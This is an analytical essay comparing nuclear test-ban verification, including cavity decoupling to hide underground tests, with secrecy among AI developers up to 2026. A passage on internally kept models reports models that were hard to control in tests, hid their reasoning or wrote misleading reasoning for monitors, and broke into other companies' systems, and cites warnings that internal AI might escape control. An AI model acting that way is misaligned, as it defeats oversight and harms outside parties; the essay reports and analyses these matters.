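Tests in the atmosphere or the ocean were fairly easy to detect from radioactive debris, radio signals and sound waves. A test deep enough underground to trap its debris could be detected from abroad only by its seismic waves, which resemble those of an earthquake. The experts at Geneva had data from just one such test, Rainier, carried out by the Americans in Nevada in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons (kt), equal to 1,700 tons of TNT.

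The experts tried to tell explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground should drop first at some stations. The method works only if a station records the first movement clearly above background noise.

| Network | Events it would identify, by the estimates of 1958 |
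|---|---|
| Existing stations | 90% of those equal to 20 kt or more, 50% at 5 kt or more, 5% at 1 kt or more |
| About 650 stations, from an American study | 90% of those equal to 1 kt or more |
| 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships, as the experts recommended | 90% of those equal to 5 kt or more |

The recommended network was a British compromise between the American study and a Soviet plan for 100 to 110 posts. Even with this network, the experts expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents to look like 5 kt explosions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* Each would be a possible false alarm that required a site visit to resolve. The experts did not settle who would decide on a visit. The West wanted to inspect every suspicious event that remained unexplained, and the Soviets wanted a veto.

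Nobody built the network, so during the moratorium the United States relied on unilateral monitoring. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* relays a working group's March 1958 judgement that the existing American system could detect a 10 kt underground explosion but could not identify it as nuclear.

The estimates soon got worse. In October 1958 the Americans had carried out more underground tests in Nevada, in the Hardtack II series. On 5 January 1959 their chief negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that explosions of a given yield resembled smaller earthquakes than the experts had assumed, and these were much more common. The recommended network would therefore reach its 90% standard only at about 20 kt, not 5 kt. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like 5 kt explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China.

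The Soviets at first refused to consider the new data because the Americans had used different instruments from those specified at Geneva. They also had better objections, since fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the two most useful explosions could measure magnitude properly, and the Americans' average included stations 1,000 to 2,000 km away, where the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves.

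The new estimates turned out to be far too pessimistic. Richards and Zavales put the true number of such earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China at about zero a year. Romney had assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He had also assumed that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to a 19 kt explosion, when it corresponds to about 10 kt in Nevada and 2.5 kt at the main Soviet test site. Seismologists had also concentrated on the fastest waves. In 1963 they found that most earthquakes produce surface waves at least five times stronger than those of comparable explosions, and this difference became a far more reliable test than the first movement of the ground.

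The Americans had good reason to revise an estimate based on a single explosion, but they were too confident in the new estimate, which relied mainly on data from two more explosions.

### Hiding an explosion in a large cavity

In early 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, described a way to hide a nuclear test. In an ordinary underground test, the explosion crushes the rock packed closely around the bomb and pushes it permanently outward, which sends out strong seismic waves. In the Rainier test, rock 110 metres from the bomb moved 15 centimetres.

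Latter proposed exploding the bomb in the middle of a large cavity, a method called cavity decoupling. The energy spreads through the whole cavity before it presses on the walls, so a larger cavity means lower pressure. If the pressure is low enough, the rock springs back instead of deforming permanently, and only a weak wave travels outward. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) points out that even a fully decoupled explosion sends out some waves, and that enlarging the cavity further does not weaken them.

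A panel of scientists under Lloyd Berkner worked out the practical details of testing in an underground cavity in March 1959. Berkner sent their calculations to Eisenhower's science adviser in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*. The cavity would contain thin air or a light gas such as hydrogen, so that radiation would carry the energy to the walls and no shock wave would strike them. If the walls could withstand 50 atmospheres, a 1 kt explosion would need a cavity with a radius of 33 metres. A state could use water to dissolve a cavity in an underground salt deposit for roughly a million dollars per kiloton.

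| Figure | Reduction in the seismic signal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Latter, early 1959 | Up to 300 times | Theory |
| Berkner panel, March 1959 | 350 to 700 times | Preliminary theory |
| Berkner panel's conclusion | 10 times or more | Judgement |
| Cowboy, 1959–60 | More than 100 times | Chemical explosions in a salt mine |
| Salmon and Sterling, 1964 and 1966 | 72 times | Nuclear explosions in a salt dome |

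If the signal were reduced 700 times, a 3.5-megaton explosion would look like a 5-kiloton one. But such an explosion would need a cavity about a kilometre across, and the panel thought the size and cost would make it very difficult to hide. The panel did not know how much pressure rock would withstand or how badly cracks would interfere. It was also puzzled that its theory predicted a signal 30 times weaker than the one observed from explosions in the open air. Because of these doubts, its formal conclusion was only "a factor of ten or more".

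The Cowboy experiments used up to a ton of explosive in a Louisiana salt mine. According to *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Cavities*, theory predicted that the seismic signal would be reduced by a factor of 132, and the measurements came fairly close. The first nuclear trial came years after the moratorium. In 1964 the United States set off a 5.3 kt bomb, Salmon, in a Mississippi salt dome, leaving a cavity with a radius of about 17 metres. In 1966 it exploded a 0.38 kt device, Sterling, in that cavity (*Sterling revisited*, Glenn, Denny and Rial, 1987). *A case study of the seismic source function* (Denny and Goodman, 1990) confirmed the original finding that the cavity had weakened the waves by a factor of 72, so Sterling's 380 tons produced a signal like that of about 5 tons.

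*Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* (Herbst, Werth and Springer, 1961) derived its reduction factor of about 300 by comparing a cavity in salt with Rainier, which was in a different rock. Salmon and Sterling were both in salt, so their result does not show that the theory was four times too optimistic.

Even a 72-fold reduction would make a 5 kt test look like one of about 70 tons, far below anything the Geneva network was meant to identify. The hard part would have been digging the cavity in secret. In 1962 the Americans expected to spend a year and $3.2 million on a cavity for a 100-ton test. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to dig it. The Salmon explosion made its cavity much more easily, but a cheater could hardly use a 5.3 kt explosion to prepare for a secret test. In 2012 the National Research Council still considered decoupling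 one of the few methods of evasion worth serious discussion, although better monitoring had made evasion harder.

Confidence in monitoring therefore fell in 1959, even though the Soviet Union was no more closed than a year earlier and scientists were still publishing. The Americans now expected more false alarms, because the Hardtack data suggested that more earthquakes would look like tests, and more missed violations, because decoupling could hide tests. Both conclusions came from new research, which the Americans presented to the Soviets. When Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe explained decoupling at Geneva in late 1959, Bethe recalled, the Russians "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". Soviet negotiators asked why a country that wanted an agreement was inventing ways to evade it.

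Existing secrecy made the new theory more worrying, because a state that let foreigners travel freely would have found it harder to hide the excavation of a huge cavity. Politics mattered too. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that opponents of a ban could stress the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters could stress how hard the method was to carry out.

### American suspicions in 1961

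For a time the negotiators made progress anyway. In February 1960 the Americans proposed to ban only those underground tests that registered above magnitude 4.75. In March the Soviets accepted this limit, provided that a moratorium covered smaller tests. The main remaining questions were the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. Then on 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. Burr and Montford write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) that the incident ended the chance of an agreement at the Paris summit later that month.

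The pause continued without a treaty, and the Americans could not tell whether the Soviets were keeping to it. The new president, John F. Kennedy, asked a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky to study the technical questions of resuming tests. The panel included Bethe, who favoured a ban, and John Foster of the Livermore weapons laboratory, who later opposed the 1963 treaty. It gave Kennedy its preliminary findings on 21 July 1961.

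The Office of the Historian's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* states that the panel did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested secretly since November 1958. The panel had evidence of some suspicious activity, but it was "equally compatible" with work unrelated to nuclear tests. The Soviets could have tested underground without leaving any evidence for American intelligence, and with three or four years of extensive secret testing, they could overtake the United States in nuclear weapons technology. But the panel saw no technical or military reason why a reasonable delay in deciding whether to resume testing would be critical.

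Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research, agreed that the evidence did not settle whether the Soviet Union had been testing in secret. Because of this, he wrote in *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (Brown)*, "it seems prudent to assume that they may have been doing so". This is reasonable as planning for the worst case, but no Soviet conduct could have removed the suspicion, because if secret tests leave no trace, a government that has never tested looks the same as one that tests regularly.

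Kennedy's National Security Council discussed the panel's findings on 8 August. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council* records Panofsky's view that a country that tries hard enough to conceal its tests can always succeed. General Lyman Lemnitzer, for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried about what the Soviets might have done since 1958. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested that they might be conducting larger nuclear experiments in laboratories than the Americans allowed themselves. Suspicion therefore led Kennedy to loosen American restraint slightly before the moratorium ended. After the meeting he raised the American limit for nuclear experiments in laboratories to the equivalent of one ton of TNT. The old limit had been ten pounds, according to *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy,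 August 8*.

Kennedy told the meeting that the United States should clearly resume testing fairly soon, although the United Nations posed a political problem. He had already decided to send his negotiator, Arthur Dean, back to Geneva for "one last try", as Bundy (1961) recorded in *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought the real choice was between testing early in 1962 and waiting a year or two longer.

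The suspicion of secret Soviet underground tests was apparently false. Richards and Zavales date the first Soviet underground nuclear explosion to 11 October 1961, after the moratorium had ended.

### The Soviet resumption

On the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing. The first explosion followed on 1 September, in the atmosphere over Kazakhstan. Time's *The Grimmest Meeting* puts the series at more than 50 tests. The largest, on 30 October, had an estimated yield of 58 megatons and was the most powerful explosion anyone had set off.

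The Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (1961) reported that Soviet preparations at the test sites had gone on "for many months" as a contingency, and that the Soviets had probably decided to use them in late July. In early 1962 another panel under Bethe concluded that much of the preliminary research for the series had taken place during the moratorium. Neither the preparations nor the research broke the Soviet promise, which covered only explosions. The American weapons laboratories, by contrast, had not been allowed to buy cable, in case it looked like preparation for a test.

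U.S. officials had very little warning of the announcement. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* says that intelligence channels had revealed it in advance and that officials drafted a reply, which the White House released about two hours after the broadcast. The officials' recorded telephone calls all date from that evening, which suggests they had hours of warning rather than days. The suspicious activity that the Panofsky panel noted in July may have been an earlier sign, but it is unclear whether this was the activity analysts later described as site preparation.

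The United States answered with a small underground test on 15 September and waited until April 1962 to test in the atmosphere. Britain was more hesitant. Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* finds that the British government was very reluctant to resume testing and that neither its military nor its atomic scientists lobbied strongly for it.

The Americans suspected cheating but had not resumed testing when the Soviets did, so false suspicion did not end the moratorium. The Soviets had also voiced a suspicion earlier in 1961, when their negotiator accused the United States of prolonging the talks so that France, which had tested its first bomb in February 1960, could do research for the Western alliance. Moscow cited the French tests when it resumed testing, but Richards and Zavales consider them a pretext.

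Preparation made a quick and very large test series possible, but it does not explain why the Soviets resumed testing. The American analysts thought that military needs, above all the development of missile defences, had been pushing the Soviets towards new tests for some time. They also thought that the crisis over West Berlin had "almost certainly" played a major role in the timing. Khrushchev was trying to force the West to accept a change in the city's status, and shows of strength earlier that summer had failed.

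Expectations about the other side may also have mattered. According to the same analysts, Soviet leaders probably believed in the spring that the Americans would soon resume testing and take the blame. Eisenhower's former science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, also thought the Soviets were hoping for this. By August the Americans still had not tested, and Soviet leaders had to decide whether to go first. Such expectations can end restraint early, as in the worked example.

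Military demand for tests, combined with the Berlin crisis, is therefore the most likely explanation for the Soviet resumption, though this rests on American analysis from the following week and not on Soviet records. If Moscow had waited, Kennedy might well have ended the moratorium in 1962, partly because of false suspicion and the American military's wish for better weapons.

### Three inspections or seven

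The attempt to negotiate a full ban continued after both sides had resumed testing. The Americans began by asking for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. By late 1962 new research had reduced their estimate of the number of unexplained seismic events, and they were ready to accept eight to ten. Khrushchev offered two or three. In early 1963 the gap narrowed to three against seven, and Burr and Montford write that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the sides could agree on how inspections would work. (The same two numbers came up in a separate dispute about automatic seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The Americans thought that seven might be enough, and Moscow would accept only three.)

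Daley argues that each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government was prepared to accept, and that neither came from seismology. The Americans now expected 10 to 15 unexplained events a year of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union. For a rough calculation, suppose there are 15, inspectors choose which ones to visit at random, and visiting the site of a test always reveals it.

| Secret tests among the 15 events | Chance of catching at least one with three inspections | With seven inspections |
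|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 47% |
| Three | 52% | 88% |

Seven inspections would have been a much stronger deterrent than three, especially against a series of tests. But neither number would have helped against a decoupled test too weak to register, because there would have been no detected event to inspect.

Khrushchev considered inspectors spies. In his memoirs he wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", an example of the transparency–security trade-off. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but the Joint Chiefs argued in April 1963 that the United States could keep its lead only by testing energetically in all environments.

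On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. For the first time he did not also insist on a moratorium on underground tests. The three governments signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August. It did not mention verification, because each side could monitor these environments well enough from outside the other's territory. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States carried on an extensive programme of underground tests. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

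By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network could have made monitoring about ten times better. If Kennedy had known this, he might have settled for three inspections, though he would still have had to persuade senators who worried about decoupling and generals who wanted to keep testing.

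## What AI developers and governments have kept back, 2019 to 2026

Training an AI model gives off no signal comparable to the seismic waves of an underground nuclear test. Large data centres are visible from above, but they look much the same whatever runs inside them. Outsiders have therefore learned about AI progress mainly from what developers choose to publish and release. The leading developers now publish much less about how they build their models than they did in 2019.

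For most of those years the developers had no agreement to hold back, so there was no mutual restraint to collapse. Their conduct is still evidence on whether rivals conceal more as a decisive capability gets closer. It also affects how much information a future agreement could rely on.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no products, announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing English prose. Researchers often published a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which others need to run it. OpenAI at first published the weights for only the smallest of four versions, because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released the two middle versions in May and August and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

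OpenAI had described GPT-2's design in a paper from the start. By August two computer scientists from Brown University had used published information to build and release their own version of the largest model. By delaying the release, OpenAI kept back the finished model for a few months but concealed little about how to make one.

OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-4 in March 2023. It sold access to the model and published its exam results in detail, but its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data, training method and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). OpenAI cited competition and safety in the report as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the time being, and that he expected safety to become more important later.

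Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had long published its research openly. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that the laboratory had tightened its internal review of papers and now held back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. Staff said it was reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its models look bad. One researcher could not imagine it publishing the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind almost all modern language models, today. The company replied that its teams could still publish.

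### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A broader measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of university researchers has published since 2023. It covers foundation models, which are large models that can serve many purposes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, in which a company gets one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it satisfies. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model (such as data and training compute), 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. The researchers score one flagship model per company. Two of them judge each indicator separately, and in 2025 they agreed on 89% of 1,300 decisions. Companies can then object or disclose more, which raised the average score that year by almost ten points.

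| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The overall average fell 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but about two thirds of that fall came from a change in which companies were scored. Several fairly open companies dropped out, and four newcomers, including the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored between 14 and 32. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell less, from 55 to 49.

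The questions also changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and Stanford CRFM's official summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the team deliberately made several indicators stricter. The rise in 2024 is just as hard to interpret, because companies submitted their own reports for the first time that year, and each used its report to publish new information on about 17 indicators on average.

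The evidence is firmer that companies became less willing to take part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral stopped submitting reports, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously given. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

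An agreement to limit training compute would depend on knowing how much compute developers use, which the leading ones no longer disclose. Of the 13 companies assessed, only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute used to train their flagship models in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all nine indicators about compute, and Google scored one. Wan and colleagues point out that the developers whose models are thought to have used the most compute disclose the least about it. However, 12 of the 13 companies published test results of their models' capabilities. A rival can therefore learn how capable these companies' models are, but very little about what the companies are doing to improve them.

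The Index also covers only released flagship models, so a company could score well while disclosing almost nothing about stronger models it uses internally.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an outside non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI, saw far more than the public did in 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. This matters for mutual restraint because a developer whose models do much of its research might quickly pull ahead of its rivals and reach a decisive capability before they could respond.

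METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included some fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what it could see. The list includes measurements from the main stages of training, the compute spent on each, test scores of internal models, Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

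METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

Readers of the assessment cannot check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential material that might help its competitors move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even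 an outsider who trusts METR completely might have interpreted it differently.

The public version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August was much more definite than the company's own analysis supported. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a compatible central estimate of just below two, but added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

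The British Parliament, like the public, has not obtained the unredacted assessment. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for it on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work", which she called a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify not publishing the material but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it confidentially with his committee. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

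This is the transparency–security trade-off, faced by a company instead of a state. Anthropic let METR's inspectors in because it could control what they passed on. The arrangement gives outsiders a credible summary and lets Anthropic keep most of its lead. But a rival that suspected METR of being too friendly to Anthropic would have almost no evidence to check that suspicion.

METR also gained more access to Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR had seen only some of this evidence, through other joint work. Six months later, METR staff were working inside Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI also began to publish some internal measures of progress late in 2026, so the trend that year was not simply towards secrecy.

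### Models that stay inside the company

Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported for the news site Axios on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released. Researchers had found them difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

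Mills had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a story of this kind, but they were anonymous and may have been more worried than their colleagues. In the statements she quotes, neither company denied the account. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

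Until recently, a developer that wanted revenue had to release its best model fairly soon. Customers and researchers could measure the model's abilities, and the dates of successive releases showed roughly how fast the developer was progressing. If a developer keeps its strongest models internal, outsiders can still measure its last release, but they no longer know how far the developer has gone beyond it.

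Keeping models private has already affected estimates of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could support the argument that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise stayed at the same speed. That argument fails once the internal models are included. Adding the most recent of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. Acceleration also means that a delay of a given length hides more progress. If progress doubles in speed, keeping a model private for six months hides as much as keeping one private for a year did before.

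Internal use also weakens the safety evidence that normally comes with a release. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models inside the laboratories had not necessarily been through much safety testing, and that the tests companies publish may not represent how they use the models themselves. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged running models without their usual public safeguards during tests in which the models broke into other companies' systems. The British government says its AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before deployment, but a model used only inside the company may not undergo such a test.

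Outsiders still sometimes learn what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and the company presented the proof openly. The break-ins revealed other models' abilities in a way no company would have chosen. But such disclosures come at irregular intervals, and nobody can work out a developer's rate of progress from them.

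Withholding models harms mutual restraint most by making caution and secret racing begin to look alike. On 30 November David Reed, a British MP, asked whether ministers had discussed with the United States "the decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier AI model". The answer, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), did not confirm any such decision. If a developer did announce such a pause, its customers would have to wait, but its own researchers could keep using the model to build the next one. A rival that saw no new release would not know whether the developer had slowed down or was using its best model for research. In the worked example, silence stopped being evidence of cheating once honest sides were silent as often as cheats. Developers that withhold models for safety move AI closer to that situation.

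### Kokotajlo's prediction

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2025 that developers would hide their most advanced systems. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system at least as good as the best human specialists at every mental task. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that an important new capability usually exists for three to nine months before developers announce it publicly. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to try to keep their system secret for longer, while using it to automate their own research.

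Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect secrecy. The company's leaders would fear a public backlash and competitors racing harder to catch up. They might also worry that somebody would shut them down or slow them down. He compares them with the managers of the Manhattan Project, who hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut off the money. Secrecy would also be easier than in earlier corporate projects, because AI systems would do work that once needed many employees, any of whom might have talked. He expects the company to tell the White House, so that the president would regard a whistleblower as a traitor.

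Kokotajlo once favoured secrecy because he thought announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he came to think that they were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China would find out anyway. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. In his view, secrecy does little to slow the main foreign rival, but it hides progress from the public and from outside scientists, who might notice dangerous mistakes. He therefore wants companies to publish the scores of their best internal systems and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally, while keeping the weights secure. He says he is not confident in any of this.

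Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, warn that AI development inside companies, often out of public view, is a serious threat to society. Yoshua Bengio is one of the founders of modern AI, and Charlotte Stix works on AI governance at Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Earlier in 2025, Stix led a longer study, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which warned that AI systems doing research inside a company might escape its control, or that the company might gain enormous power before anyone outside noticed.

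Events up to December 2026 fit part of Kokotajlo's prediction. Both leading companies were using unreleased models that were much stronger than their public ones, and Anthropic redacted evidence because it might help competitors, which is one of the reasons he gave. But neither company hid that it had such models. Their leaders called for limits on the pace of development, which is an unlikely way to avoid a backlash or regulators' attention. Many employees talked to journalists. The strict version of his prediction remains untested because, by Mills's account, the internal models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

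### Governments

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreign customers' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

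The exemption makes sense because a government cannot recall a published paper. Under it, foreigners would keep everything Chinese developers have already published, and the provision for simplified licences suggests that officials want open releases to continue under some supervision. The effect on new work is uncertain. If a developer needs permission before it releases a listed technology, the ministry will be able to delay or refuse publication, as Breit's committee did for American uranium papers in 1940.

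Even a mild version could cause false suspicion. American analysts learn much about Chinese AI from the models that Chinese companies release. If those releases slowed because companies were waiting for licences, analysts might conclude that China was hiding a breakthrough.

The United States has a precedent for much stricter secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government. The government is not known to have classified private AI research in this way. It can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, but that has little effect on methods that companies never try to patent. It does classify some of its own work on AI, such as an annex to President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum.

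American export policy has treated published models much as the Chinese draft does. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules that restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced that May that it would withdraw the rules. So far, American companies have decided for themselves what to conceal about their research, and the government has mostly classified its own uses of AI.

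### Why developers withhold information

Fear of misuse explains the delay over GPT-2 and is a good reason to keep the weights of a dangerous model private. It is much less convincing for other facts. In the 2025 Index, ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models, and nobody can make a weapon out of an electricity bill. (A competitor might use one to estimate training compute.)

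Lawsuits explain another part of the secrecy. Authors and publishers have sued several developers over the text used in training, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion, so companies have good reason not to list their data sources. Wan and colleagues think fear of liability also discourages companies from reporting risks. But copyright law gives companies no reason to hide training compute, and Anthropic cited competitors when it justified its redactions and did not mention litigation.

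Commercial competition explains more of the secrecy. Sutskever gave it as his main reason in 2023, and Google DeepMind's staff gave the same reason in 2025. It also fits the Index, where companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what goes into their models, presumably because business customers ask for that information. And it explains secrecy at companies that nobody expects to reach a decisive capability first, such as Midjourney, which makes an image generator and scored 14, and Mistral, whose score fell 37 points in a year.

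Wan and colleagues infer from the wide range of scores that openness is largely a company's own choice. IBM earned every point available for disclosing data, compute and other inputs, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. This shows that a business can be open, but IBM's small models contain little that a leading developer would want to copy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which have much more to lose from disclosure, all scored between 31 and 46.

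Developers slightly behind the leaders provide a better test of whether nearness to a decisive capability leads to secrecy. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the four strongest models in one widely used ranking were closed and the next four were open, meaning anyone could download their weights. Open models were about four months behind closed ones on average. A developer four months behind is almost as near to a decisive capability as the leader, so if nearness alone produced secrecy, it should hide almost as much. Instead, it releases its weights. Having a lead to protect therefore seems to matter more for secrecy than being near a decisive capability.

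Releasing weights makes a model only partly open. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the full recipe for its training data, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which all release weights, averaged only 30 on the Index. But on compute, where a developer can most easily protect a lead by staying silent, DeepSeek satisfied four of the nine indicators, while OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied none.

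The same contrast exists within single companies. Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models but not those of Gemini, and in August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models weaker than its best. Each company faces the same courts whichever model it releases, so lawsuits cannot explain the difference. Either protecting a lead or fear of misuse can explain it, because a stronger model is more useful to both competitors and criminals.

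It is hard to tell whether leading developers keep secrets for commercial reasons or because they are close to a breakthrough. The evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment concerned how AI speeds up AI development. A company would guard an ordinary trade secret in the same way, and this one becomes more valuable to every rival as the decisive capability approaches. The comparison with open developers shows that not everyone becomes secretive near a breakthrough, but it is consistent with leaders doing so because the breakthrough makes their lead more valuable.

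Developers that trail the leaders may yet start to withhold their work too. Meta was for years the main American publisher of open weights, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it released.

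## OpenAI and Anthropic publish internal measures of progress, late 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, a measurement that AI companies normally keep to themselves. Twelve days later Anthropic published a similar chart for its own models. Both charts include models that the companies had not released. The companies disclosed this even though both thought AI might soon do much of the work of improving itself, a situation in which the theory of secrecy near a breakthrough predicts that they would disclose less.

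Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing the figures "took some consideration" because they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. He thought the industry's urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He noted that laboratories rarely share such data and said he was "responding in kind". Only a month earlier, Anthropic had removed much of the evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research because the evidence might help competitors.

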